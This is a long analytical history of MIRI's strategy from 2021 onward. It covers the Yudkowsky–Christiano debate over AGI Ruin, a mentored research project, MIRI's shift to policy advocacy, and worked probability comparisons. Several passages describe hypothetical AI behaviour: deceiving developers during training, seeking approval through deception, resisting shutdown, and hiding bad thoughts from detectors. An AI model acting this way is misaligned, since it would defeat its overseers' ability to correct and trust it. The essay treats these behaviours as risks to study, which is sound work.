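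Yudkowsky argued that developers cannot avoid the danger by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one. He concluded that the first aligned AGI must be able to perform a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He said he did not advocate this and meant it only as a rough measure of the power required. In 2017 MIRI had hoped for a minimal aligned AGI that could end the period of acute danger. Yudkowsky still thought such a system was necessary, but he no longer expected anyone to align it in time.

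Christiano agreed that developers have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but he thought they could learn about alignment beforehand. Researchers can build toy models of alignment failures, set standards for understanding a network's internals that current methods do not meet, and work on unanswered theoretical questions. He worried that developers can make money from AI without solving any of these problems, so nothing forces them to wait. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only a little harder.

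Yudkowsky also distrusted early experiments because some problems may appear only in very capable systems, and one of the first could be a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, half of the others will appear only after developers can no longer trust what they see. Christiano answered that researchers can deliberately study deception in weaker systems. If they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference, and if they succeed, they can observe the later ones. His reasoning holds if a solution that works in a weak system also works in a strong one, which Yudkowsky doubted.

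### Goals that training does not fix

Suppose a developer rewards a system whenever its operators approve of its reports. A system whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to win approval will score equally well as long as honesty is the easiest way to get approval. Once deception works better, the second system will start to deceive the operators.

*AGI Ruin* argues more generally that training acts on what a system does, and Yudkowsky knew of no method for putting a particular goal inside a system or checking that it is there. His main evidence was human evolution, which Soares had also cited in 2018. He thought examining a system's thoughts would only partly help, because training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that the detector misses.

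Christiano accepted that training a system to earn a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward, and that many different motives would produce good behaviour in training. But he thought animal breeding was a better guide than evolution to how badly this would turn out, because developers can shape training on purpose. He expected that humans bred to be friendly and open to correction would be so across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these humans kept supervising the breeding, he thought it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

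Breeding is a closer analogy than evolution because breeders have intentions. But breeders also select on outward behaviour, which is the weakness Yudkowsky described. The comparison makes success look more likely, but it doesn't show how far beyond the tested range the friendliness would last, and Christiano called his own conclusion tentative.

### Abilities that outrun safety

Yudkowsky also argued that good behaviour should break down as a system becomes more capable. Training corrects a system's false beliefs about the world because they cause failed predictions, but a goal that differs from the intended one only in situations that have not come up yet causes no errors for training to correct. Skill at understanding the world should therefore carry over to new situations better than good intentions do. Human intelligence, for example, carried over from the savannah to Moon landings,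 while the drive to have many children did not survive the invention of contraception.

Soares called an abrupt version of this a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly become general and whatever had kept it safe stops working. Thomas Kwa, who spent a year studying the idea at MIRI, described it as the observation that abilities sometimes generalise further than alignment, and the claim that practical AGI designs will probably meet the conditions for this. He did not consider it a well-defined type of failure.

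Yudkowsky thought corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, was the property most likely to break. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept being shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. Yudkowsky compared training a powerful reasoner to be corrigible with teaching arithmetic with the single exception that 222 + 222 = 555. The pupil may repeat the exception in class but is likely to drop it when working on new problems.

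Christiano agreed that a system learns an accurate picture of the world more reliably than it learns to be nice. But he didn't think the change from safe systems to dangerous ones had to be sudden, because developers could keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increased. He also gave little weight to MIRI's failure with corrigibility, because society had put very little work into alignment and he thought MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had also found MIRI's output modest in 2016.

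The two men disagreed mainly about how smoothly AI abilities would grow, and neither could settle that in 2022. Gradual growth alone does not guarantee safety. If each of ten small steps had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through all ten would be only about 60%. Christiano's case depends on developers noticing losses of alignment and repairing them as they go. That seems feasible if the steps are slow and the developers are careful, but he himself worried that they would not be.

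### Research that more people cannot hurry

Yudkowsky wrote that spending a billion dollars on the field would mostly produce noise, because neither funders nor most researchers could tell real progress from fake progress. He also thought hiring famous geniuses from other subjects would not help much, since they had proved themselves in fields where good and bad results are easy to tell apart.

In 2022 Soares also argued that some alignment research can be divided among many people, but some steps need the results of earlier ones. If alignment requires eight such steps and each takes three years, it will take 24 years, whether the field employs 50 people or 5,000. If AGI is ten years away, extra researchers help only by shortening the steps or finding a route with fewer of them. Nobody knew how many steps alignment needed, so the argument can't be used to estimate how long it will take. But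 it is a reason for concern, and it suggests that delaying AGI may help more than enlarging the field.

Christiano thought AI systems would soon be able to suggest research ideas, find the flaws in them and propose repairs, and that they would be doing so long before they became catastrophically dangerous. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it should also be greatly speeding up work on alignment. That could shorten each of Soares's steps. But faster AI research would also bring AGI closer, so the number of years gained may be small, and Christiano did not claim that AI's help would eliminate the problem.

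They also disagreed about whether people could use such help safely. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can check a plan that depends on facts only the machine understands. Christiano replied that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than producing it. This is usually true of a proof or a working device, but it is less clear for alignment, where researchers had spent years disagreeing about which of their ideas were any good.

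### How confident the case allowed anyone to be

Christiano's broadest complaint was that *AGI Ruin* contained many good considerations but drew conclusions much stronger than they supported. He argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions were as well founded as Yudkowsky believed, they should help him make predictions, and he offered to compete with him on any questions Yudkowsky chose. He recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly bet that the Higgs boson did not exist and had expected AGI to come from a small group instead of a large industry.

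He also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else could have written the list. His own centre had published a report describing at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity, about half of which were not on Yudkowsky's list.

In the comments, one of Yudkowsky's opponents from the 2021 debates praised his intuitions about the broad direction of progress. But Yudkowsky had often said he found his ideas hard to explain, and the commenter thought that anyone who understood them well enough to be so confident would have found it easier. MIRI could answer with its idea of deconfusion, which held that a researcher like Faraday can be right for years before anyone can put the ideas into words. Outsiders, however, could not tell such a researcher from one who was confused.

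Yudkowsky made a strong case that alignment could fail in several ways and that nobody had a solution ready. He did not establish that failure was nearly certain, because that would require AI's abilities to grow suddenly, researchers to learn little of use beforehand, and AI to give them little help, and Christiano had reasonable grounds to doubt each of these. MIRI could justify giving up on solving alignment itself with the much weaker belief that its research would probably not be finished in time, and its record since 2017 supported that belief quite well.

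### A year of research under Soares

MIRI was still trying to make progress on alignment. In September 2022 Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett began a project with Soares as their part-time mentor, and three more researchers joined later. They set out to describe the sharp left turn but ended up studying idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Kwa described the project in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue in which Bird Concept and Raemon, who both use pseudonyms, asked most of the questions.

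Kwa was disappointed with the results. The team would take up a problem, find it intractable or beside the point, and drop it after a few days or months. They talked to Soares about four hours a day, but only one week in six, so they could go far in a wrong direction before he told them. Kwa also found Soares hard to disagree with, because he became visibly distressed when he thought somebody had misunderstood.

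Secrecy made this worse. Soares did not share most of his detailed ideas with the team, because they were close to insights about capabilities and he thought the team too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. The researchers needed his permission to share what he did tell them. Since the project consisted largely of learning to think as he did, they could seldom tell which thoughts they were free to share, so they mostly shared nothing. When Kwa finally discussed the work with Buck Shlegeris, who had left MIRI, Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have quit months earlier had he heard them sooner. Soares had listed the loss of outside criticism among the drawbacks of non-publication in 2018.

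Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, had a much better time. He had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and he thought the rules on secrecy were basically reasonable. In one project he described, he wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. He built the agent around a Bayes net, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another. Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to predict its own future planning, which led the team to the same questions that had led MIRI to logical induction years before. Gillen understood the earlier work better afterwards, but he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

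Hebbar was still excited about a direction he had begun that June. Barnett's view lay between Kwa's and Gillen's. He thought the team had lost several months on work that Soares did not find promising, but had gained a view of the problem that nobody could get from MIRI's publications. He was trying to decide whether, even if MIRI was right about alignment, the technical side was too hard and people should turn to communications and politics instead.

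Soares replied that the account left out how the project had started. Hebbar had asked for mentoring, and Soares had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much time, so they settled on occasional attention as a grudging compromise. In response to Kwa's wish for concrete problems, Soares said that if he saw a way to solve alignment through experiments on a small language model, he would be running them.

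The group was small and had little research experience, and its mentor had never expected much, so its failure is weak evidence about whether alignment is tractable. It is better evidence of MIRI's situation two years after giving up its main programme. MIRI could pay for researchers, but its president could not give them enough of his time or tell them what he thought.

Kwa concluded that research of this kind needs more data and fewer attempts to reason from first principles. He noted that John von Neumann had worked out from theory that heredity must use a digital code, but that biologists learned how it works from X-ray images of DNA. In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a reader defended early-stage deconfusion and disputed several of Kwa's examples. Kwa changed his mind about one of them, Einstein's discovery of relativity, which he had said would have been easy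 with enough observations.

### Why pessimism did not lead to advocacy

MIRI did not prioritize asking governments for more time in 2021 or 2022, although this is an obvious response if alignment will not be ready soon enough. Its logs and lists were for people already working on the problem, and *AGI Ruin* tells readers who do not know the basic arguments to start elsewhere. MIRI also let its newsletter lapse after July 2022.

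MIRI later explained that it had expected even less from governments than from alignment research, because an international halt seemed obviously hard to agree on and enforce. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that humanity could not simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. Even if every powerful developer held back, he thought, this would only postpone the danger unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Christiano was not optimistic about governments either. He saw a hard problem of international coordination, and COVID-19 had lowered his confidence that people rise to a new challenge.

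But Christiano also found a weakness in MIRI's reasoning. Several of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts used an AGI to impose a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Someone would first have to build and align a system able to overpower every government, which Yudkowsky thought would almost certainly end in disaster. Governments could instead adopt the same policy themselves. Christiano agreed that this would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought it was much more likely than Yudkowsky thought human survival was. He argued that preferring the AGI plan required extreme confidence about how governments behave, and he saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough about them to justify it.

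The objection becomes stronger as pessimism about alignment grows. Someone who gives alignment a 30% chance of success can dismiss a 3% chance of an international halt, but someone who gives alignment 1% cannot. MIRI's answer is consistent but hard to check, because it published no comparison of the two chances. The people who made its estimate of governments had also spent their careers on mathematics and software, and had hardly tested that estimate. MIRI would have learned something about its accuracy by having a few staff talk to officials, and could easily have afforded them after May 2021.

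## 2023: the decision to put policy and communications first

In 2023, largely without planning to, MIRI got some evidence of how politicians and the public would respond to its warnings. Yudkowsky took his case to general audiences, who responded better than MIRI had predicted, and that year MIRI made policy and communications a higher priority than research.

MIRI began its public advocacy before it became more hopeful about policy in 2023. In the discussion of its October 2023 leadership announcement, an employee recalled that by late December 2022 MIRI had already joined the people calling for a stop to AGI development, mostly on principle and "for lack of any better ideas" than to state its views and hope that this helped. Speaking out before having much hope that it will work is sensible when it takes little effort and other people's reactions are informative, but it means that MIRI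 had not predicted the change in public opinion that it came to rely on.

### A more receptive public

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reportedly had 100 million users within two months. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March. MIRI (2024) later wrote that GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. These staff came to find it more plausible that developers would need few or no further advances in algorithms to build an AGI capable of destroying the world. AlphaGo had shifted MIRI's views in the same direction in 2017.

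On 20 February Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. The hosts had planned an episode on AI and came away badly shaken. They titled it *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). In a follow-up, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, one host quoted a line he attributed to an executive director at MIRI, "We've given up hope, but not the fight," and asked Yudkowsky about it.

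A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months would not help. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He called on governments to shut down large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. He also wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed on to the ban, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

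Yudkowsky explained in the article why he was asking for so much. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might kill everyone, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this reaction saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to people inside the industry.

Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing. The sentence about airstrikes drew much of the criticism. Gretta Duleba, who helped edit the draft and later became MIRI's communications manager, said that MIRI had not foreseen how people would take it and that she was comfortable calling the wording a mistake. She regretted that the sentence was unclear, but Yudkowsky's proposal does imply some threat of force, because an agreement that any country could ignore by declining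 to sign would not stop AGI.

In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. MIRI was especially pleased that the statement named extinction and that any politician could understand it.

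Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited to a Senate forum on AI risk in December. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined MIRI's communications staff, reported that Bourgon was heartened by how far the debate had come. MIRI had already announced its change of focus in October, so the forum cannot have caused that decision.

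### New leadership and a new strategy

By then Bourgon had taken over from Soares with the title of chief executive, on trial from February and officially from June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chaired the board. The three disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget.

Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths, but that new political possibilities had improved matters somewhat. Bourgon wrote more frankly in the comments that Soares, the chief executive, and Yudkowsky, a founder, openly showed their despair, and that this had been hard on the organisation. A change of strategy gave the staff something to do that their leaders had not already given up on. That may have made the new evidence more welcome, but it doesn't mean the evidence was wrong.

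In January 2024 MIRI published Bourgon's full explanation, which set three objectives. The first was policy, where MIRI would try to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people. The second was communications, which would support the policy work by explaining MIRI's view of the danger to a wide audience. The third was research, which would continue, partly on alignment and partly in support of the other two objectives, but probably with a lower priority.

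MIRI did not think governments were ready to agree to a halt. As a fallback, it proposed an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if policymakers later decide it is necessary. A government can act quickly against a training run only if it already knows where the large clusters of chips are and has a law that lets it intervene. Politicians who doubt that AI is dangerous could vote for these preparations because they don't commit anyone to a shutdown.

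MIRI wanted the halt to be temporary, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. But Soares and Yudkowsky no longer thought people should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first, for instance by running detailed copies of brains on computers, and then leave alignment to those smarter minds. Other staff were more hopeful about ordinary research.

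Bourgon also reported a poll from the autumn of 2023, in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would be until AGI. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but one answer of 52 years raised it, so the median better reflects what a typical researcher thought. In 2017, MIRI's senior staff had thought there was a less than even chance that anyone would build AGI by 2035. The two groups differ, but the expected date had clearly moved earlier.

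### Why MIRI needed two changes of mind

MIRI gave two reasons for the new priorities, neither of which would have been enough by itself. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it now thought public communication was more likely to lead to government action.

Losing hope in research was not enough to make MIRI prioritize governments in 2021 and 2022. But that pessimism still mattered to one employee, who wrote in a LessWrong discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that they would be much less keen on government intervention if alignment looked solvable in time.

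A simple formula makes the dependence explicit. Let *h* be the chance of a halt, *a* the chance that someone solves alignment if there is a halt, and *b* the chance that someone solves it without one. The chance of success is then

*P* = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*.

MIRI published no such estimates, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose *h* = 0.05, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, which makes *P* about 3.5%. If advocacy raises *h* by 0.01, *P* rises by 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.01) = 0.0049. If the same money spent on research would raise *a* by 0.01 and *b* by 0.001, *P* would rise by 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00145, less than a third as much.

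If advocacy raises *h* by only 0.001, however, it adds 0.00049, which is less than research adds. Research also adds more than advocacy if it is more productive, for example if it raises *b* by 0.01 instead of 0.001.

| Illustrative beliefs | Advocacy adds | Research adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research productive, governments hard to move | 0.00049 | 0.01000 | Research |
| Research unproductive, governments hard to move | 0.00049 | 0.00145 | Research |
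| Research productive, governments easier to move | 0.00490 | 0.01000 | Research |
| Research unproductive, governments easier to move | 0.00490 | 0.00145 | Advocacy |

On these figures, only someone who has changed their mind about both research and governments should switch. A much larger change in just one of those beliefs could be enough to justify switching, but MIRI described its new hope as modest.

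Each percentage point that advocacy adds to *h*, the chance of a halt, is worth *a* − *b*, whether *h* starts at 5% or at 0.5%. MIRI could therefore call a halt very unlikely and still work for one without contradicting itself. Its own argument was slightly different, because it compared whole plans by their chances of success. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed less likely still. But a small charity needs to know where its own work would change those chances most. The plan most likely to succeed may already have enough people working on it, or may depend on things that no charity can affect.

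The result also depends on *a*, and MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about it. Yudkowsky had written on Twitter that he no longer believed this civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, unless it enhanced human intelligence first. If *a* is 0.1 instead of 0.5, raising *h* by 0.01 adds only 0.0009, which is less than research adds. Advocacy adds more than research only if *a* is above about 0.155. Yudkowsky's pessimism about research during a halt thus undermines the case for seeking one, unless the halt lasts long enough for enhancement to work. Several commenters on the update thought that useful gene editing or copies of brains were decades away, though others disagreed. MIRI needed governments to agree to a halt and maintain it for perhaps a generation.

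In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

### What press attention shows about a treaty

The belief that advocacy could move governments was the newer of the two and had less evidence behind it. In 2023 MIRI learned that many people would read an article about extinction, that senators would ask about it, and that prominent scientists would sign a one-sentence statement. But a halt requires rival governments to give up a technology each hopes to profit from, let others check that they have, and punish whoever cheats.

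As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a halt needs strong public concern, then strict laws in the leading countries, then an agreement between them, and finally enforcement that works, and that the events of 2023 doubled the chance of strong public concern from 25% to 50%. If each later step has a one in four chance once the one before it has happened, *h* rises by about 0.004, just over the 0.003 at which advocacy matches research in the example above. If each later step has a one in ten chance, *h* rises by 0.00025, which is far too little. The reception of the TIME article helps to estimate public concern but is very weak evidence about the later steps.

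MIRI also wasn't responsible for most of the change. ChatGPT reached far more people than Yudkowsky did, and MIRI described the public statements by Hinton and Bengio as pivotal. MIRI's decision depended on how much its further efforts would add.

Page views are also a poor measure of persuasion. One reader sent the TIME article to four friends who did not work on AI. One of them could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought the experts' fears justified slowing down. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Surveys would have been better evidence. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate these risks, told MIRI that it had measured the article's effect on readers, with fairly good results. Even a persuaded reader may not vote on the issue or care about it a year later.

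Governments had begun to act by then, though not in the way MIRI wanted. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that included reporting requirements for some large models. The British government held an international summit in November, and six months later MIRI considered its results limited. The European Union passed its AI Act in March 2024, with evaluation and reporting rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. None of these measures stopped anyone from training a larger model. The companies whose leaders had signed the statement on extinction kept building stronger systems, so their signatures were weak evidence that they would accept a halt.

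MIRI had a better reason to focus on policy than the attention AI was getting. Bourgon wrote that even if policymakers rejected a halt now, they might set precedents and lay groundwork that would matter later, for example after an AI disaster that was serious but did not end humanity. Laws passed after disasters often draw on existing proposals. This argument supports the off-switch particularly well, because an off-switch would be valuable even if governments were not yet persuaded of the whole danger. But the argument assumes that a warning will come and leave enough time to react, and Yudkowsky had long argued that it might not.

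### Whether MIRI was suited to the work

In 2018 Soares had ruled out outreach as a poor use of MIRI's strengths. MIRI still had the same leaders in 2023. When someone asked that year whether it would talk to policymakers directly, an employee called that "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". American tax law also limits how much of its budget a charity like MIRI can spend to influence legislation. Duleba therefore expected MIRI to advise allies such as the Center for AI Policy instead of starting a policy division. A commenter pointed out that charities commonly avoid the limit by setting up a sister organisation.

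There were good reasons for part of the change. Other groups were already recruiting researchers to the field, which Soares had been declining to do, but in late 2023 few organisations were telling the public that nobody should build superintelligence. MIRI had been thinking about the subject for twenty years. The work also didn't demand much research skill. MIRI's staff had collected the couple of dozen questions that journalists and the public asked most often, and anyone who knows the basic arguments can answer a typical one, such as why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI. MIRI also had about $20 million in reserve, so it could afford to learn how to do the work.

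Before 2023, many people at MIRI avoided talking about how powerful AI could become, for fear of encouraging others to build it faster. By the time of the leadership announcement, many of them thought AI had already drawn so much money and attention that silence no longer helped. A similar fear had been one of the reasons for keeping research private since 2018. The change of mind about warnings does not settle whether to publish technical results, since developers cannot learn how to build AI from a warning. But AI was advancing quickly without MIRI's help, which weakened both arguments for silence.

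Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired in 2023 to manage its research, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update signed only "Lisa". She agreed that MIRI could help with communications and policy in the short term, but she thought research was its greater comparative advantage in the longer term and wanted it to hire more researchers for empirical work. She did not expect much success with regulation in the next one to three years. She wanted technical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and the people who run AI companies, rather than public philosophical ones. She also thought that nobody yet knew how to write safety standards around meaningful measurements, and that independent organisations like MIRI should help to work it out.

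Thiergart's proposal uses research to raise *h*, so it does not fit neatly on either side of the formula. A government cannot enforce a limit on dangerous systems without a way to recognise them, and regulators may trust a technical report more than a magazine article. Her plan also made better use of MIRI's existing staff. Its weakness was that a slow effort to build scientific agreement might finish too late if the median researcher was right about AGI in nine years. Politicians also do not always follow scientific agreement. Within months, MIRI took up part of her idea by giving her a new team for technical governance, the study of how rules for AI could be specified, verified and enforced.

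### The risk of discouraging researchers

One commenter on the update wrote that by giving up on alignment, MIRI had demoralised young people who might have solved it. Another predicted that the new strategy would gain MIRI little political influence but would put people off technical research.

In the illustrative example, if advocacy raises *h* by 0.01, discouragement cancels the benefit only if the resulting loss is more than three times what MIRI's own research would have added. A loss that large is possible, because MIRI employed few researchers and influenced many more. If advocacy raises *h* by only 0.001, a much smaller loss would leave the world worse off. The two predictions are most serious together, because failed advocacy brings no benefit to offset the loss.

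Someone replied in the same thread that people should do what they think works, and not pretend to have hope to keep others trying. MIRI could hardly have hidden its pessimism after *AGI Ruin*, but it could have presented the change as a judgement about its own abilities. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and said that humanity, not just MIRI, should not be attempting alignment at its current level of intelligence.

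Another commenter challenged the pessimism itself, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A field can look hopeless because everybody in it has the same wrong idea. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought light must travel through, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The commenter thought a solution within ten years was possible and wanted more people working from different assumptions. So few attempts are poor evidence that a problem is insoluble, but they are better evidence that it would not be solved soon, and MIRI needed only that weaker claim. Still, if the commenter was right, the cheapest way to raise *b* was to pay for new people with new ideas, and MIRI's record with its own ideas was little evidence of how well that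 would work.

Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI about strategy since 2011, worried about its credibility. He recalled that MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and suspected it was now overconfident in the opposite direction. He argued that if Yudkowsky was right that this civilisation cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work, policymakers could not tell that Yudkowsky was right either. He also worried that if alignment seemed to make progress in the next few years, the public might stop listening to MIRI and others who wanted a pause. He suggested giving more weight to other reasons for slowing down, such as the danger of humans with godlike power.

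An employee answered that MIRI would say what it believed and ought to lose credibility if it was wrong. Policymakers could not easily check whether alignment was generations away, but they could see that it was unsolved, that experts disagreed about how to solve it, and that many leaders of the field feared failure. The employee also thought that warning about people misusing superintelligence would encourage governments to race for it. This is a good answer about honesty, but a practical risk remains, because a public that cannot judge alignment research may be reassured by progress that isn't real.

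### What GPT-4 should have changed

In its January update, MIRI counted GPT-4 as bad news because it suggested that AGI was closer. Matthew Barnett had argued a few months earlier, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), that GPT-4 was also good news about alignment and that MIRI should have become somewhat less pessimistic.

Barnett's argument starts from an old parable by Yudkowsky. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be farther from its centre. A genie grants the wish by hurling her out. You wanted her alive and unburned, along with many other things you did not think to mention. Barnett took the parable to mean that it would be hard to give a machine a usable function that ranks outcomes roughly as a person would. GPT-4 could already do much of this. It gave sensible answers when people asked whether an outcome was good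 or bad, and it usually followed instructions as they were meant.

Barnett distinguished three things: an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult to find out what those values recommend, and an AI that cares about acting on them. He did not accuse MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and he accepted that GPT-4 had not solved the problem of making an AI care. He claimed that MIRI had also expected the function to be hard to get. In a 2017 talk, for instance, Soares had shown the *Fantasia* scene in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and had called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Bensinger had admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would use language so well so early.

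Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody knew how to put anything there reliably. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but had never been held up by the lack of them. *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, a short reply in the same discussion, gave the underlying reason: reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences.

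Soares doubted that GPT-4 could name a goal that would stay good when a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could. He considered this different from knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, and he thought ordinary people could not name such a goal directly either. He thought the best approach was probably to give the machine the goal of doing whatever people would want after careful reflection, but that a model's slightly wrong picture of human reflection could lead to a very different future. When Barnett asked for a moral task that models would still fail by 2028, Soares proposed training one only on text from before 1991 and seeing whether it invented this indirect approach. He conceded that this would test the relevant ability only loosely.

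Bensinger asked what had been gained, since a programmer could always have had the machine consult a person. Someone else answered that a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow each of its decisions. Another participant pointed out that a model that understands the world better makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Training becomes safer only if the right goal gets easier to reach relative to the wrong ones, and GPT-4's good answers do not show that.

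MIRI was right about much of the history. Soares and Fallenstein had written in 2014 that a system could understand its designers' intentions without being motivated by them. But Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Bensinger took this to be about connecting those preferences to an AI's goals, which is plausible, though Barnett's reading is too. Barnett later regretted his careless wording, which had led many people to attack a claim he did not make. Even if Barnett was right about the function, a correct adjustment would have been small, because Soares had always put most of the difficulty elsewhere.

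GPT-4 had a working knowledge of words like "honest" and "harmless" well before AGI, and MIRI had not expected researchers to have such a tool so early. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay responding to MIRI's later book, argues that an early grasp of human concepts may affect what a system comes to want, though it grants that a system can know these concepts and not care about them. MIRI shortened its timelines because of GPT-4 but gave no sign in the update that it had considered this possible benefit.

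The benefit affects the choice between advocacy and research mainly if it makes research more productive. Suppose *b* is really 0.2. Raising *h* by 0.01 then adds 0.003, which is still twice what research adds at the old rate. But if better models also let researchers raise *b* by 0.005 with the same money, research adds 0.00525 and becomes the better choice. A person can want a halt without sharing MIRI's extreme pessimism. Wei Dai put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, and thought that more than enough to justify something like a pause. MIRI's further decision to put its own research second depended on its greater pessimism.

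## 2024: the end of the Agent Foundations team and the building of new ones

In its January 2024 update, MIRI put policy and communications first, but also said it was continuing its alignment research and expanding its research team. In June it announced that the Agent Foundations team, which had produced logical induction and *Embedded Agency*, would leave at the end of the month. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues would carry on as independent researchers.

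Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. As AI advanced, they increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities. MIRI's senior leaders considered changing what the team worked on or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity accepts donations on behalf of a project and handles its administration. The team would have relied on donations made specifically for it, like AI Impacts, another research group. MIRI instead parted ways with the team, saying only that this "made the most sense".

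The stated reason fits what MIRI believed. Soares and Fallenstein had wanted research that would help whether AGI took ten years or a hundred, but by the autumn of 2023 the typical MIRI researcher expected it in nine years, and nobody could say when the theory would be finished. These beliefs do not explain why MIRI turned down fiscal sponsorship. Donors would have paid the salaries, so MIRI could have doubted the research and still hosted it with some administrative work.

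In August, Abram Demski, a member of the team, described the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. Taking part in the decision had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and then he had to look for jobs and grants. MIRI was therefore reconsidering the team within months of its January promise, perhaps sooner. It kept a little of the work going. When Roko (2024) asked on a public forum what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications staff listed some alignment research, "though much less than before".

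Demski's years at MIRI had also left him somewhat burned out on secrecy, though he still thought that some work, roughly the kind that could produce dangerous capabilities, should stay private. It had never been clear to him what was supposed to happen if the researchers found something good enough. He thought secrecy slowed research down significantly because it removed feedback, whereas Soares had predicted in 2018 that the same policy would bring a "significant net speed-up". Neither man measured the effect, but Demski had joined the staff in 2017 and could compare secret work with the public work he was known for.

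### Where the researchers went

Demski opened a Patreon page to collect monthly donations, though he did not expect to live on them. Several people inside and outside MIRI told him to continue roughly the same work. By January 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), he had grants and donations to cover his research for 2025 and 2026 and was looking for funding for 2027.

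Demski's main subject is still tiling, the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that keep it safe, even if everything else about it changes. An agent can easily preserve them by copying itself, but if it builds a smarter successor, it cannot predict in detail what the successor will do. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. In a paper for a 2024 conference, Demski treated self-modification as a special class of actions that always work and whose effects the agent knows. A follow-up in 2025 dropped that assumption and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. This is more realistic, because a robot can damage its computer by walking into a wall, not only by rewriting its code. Demski called the follow-up an incremental improvement.

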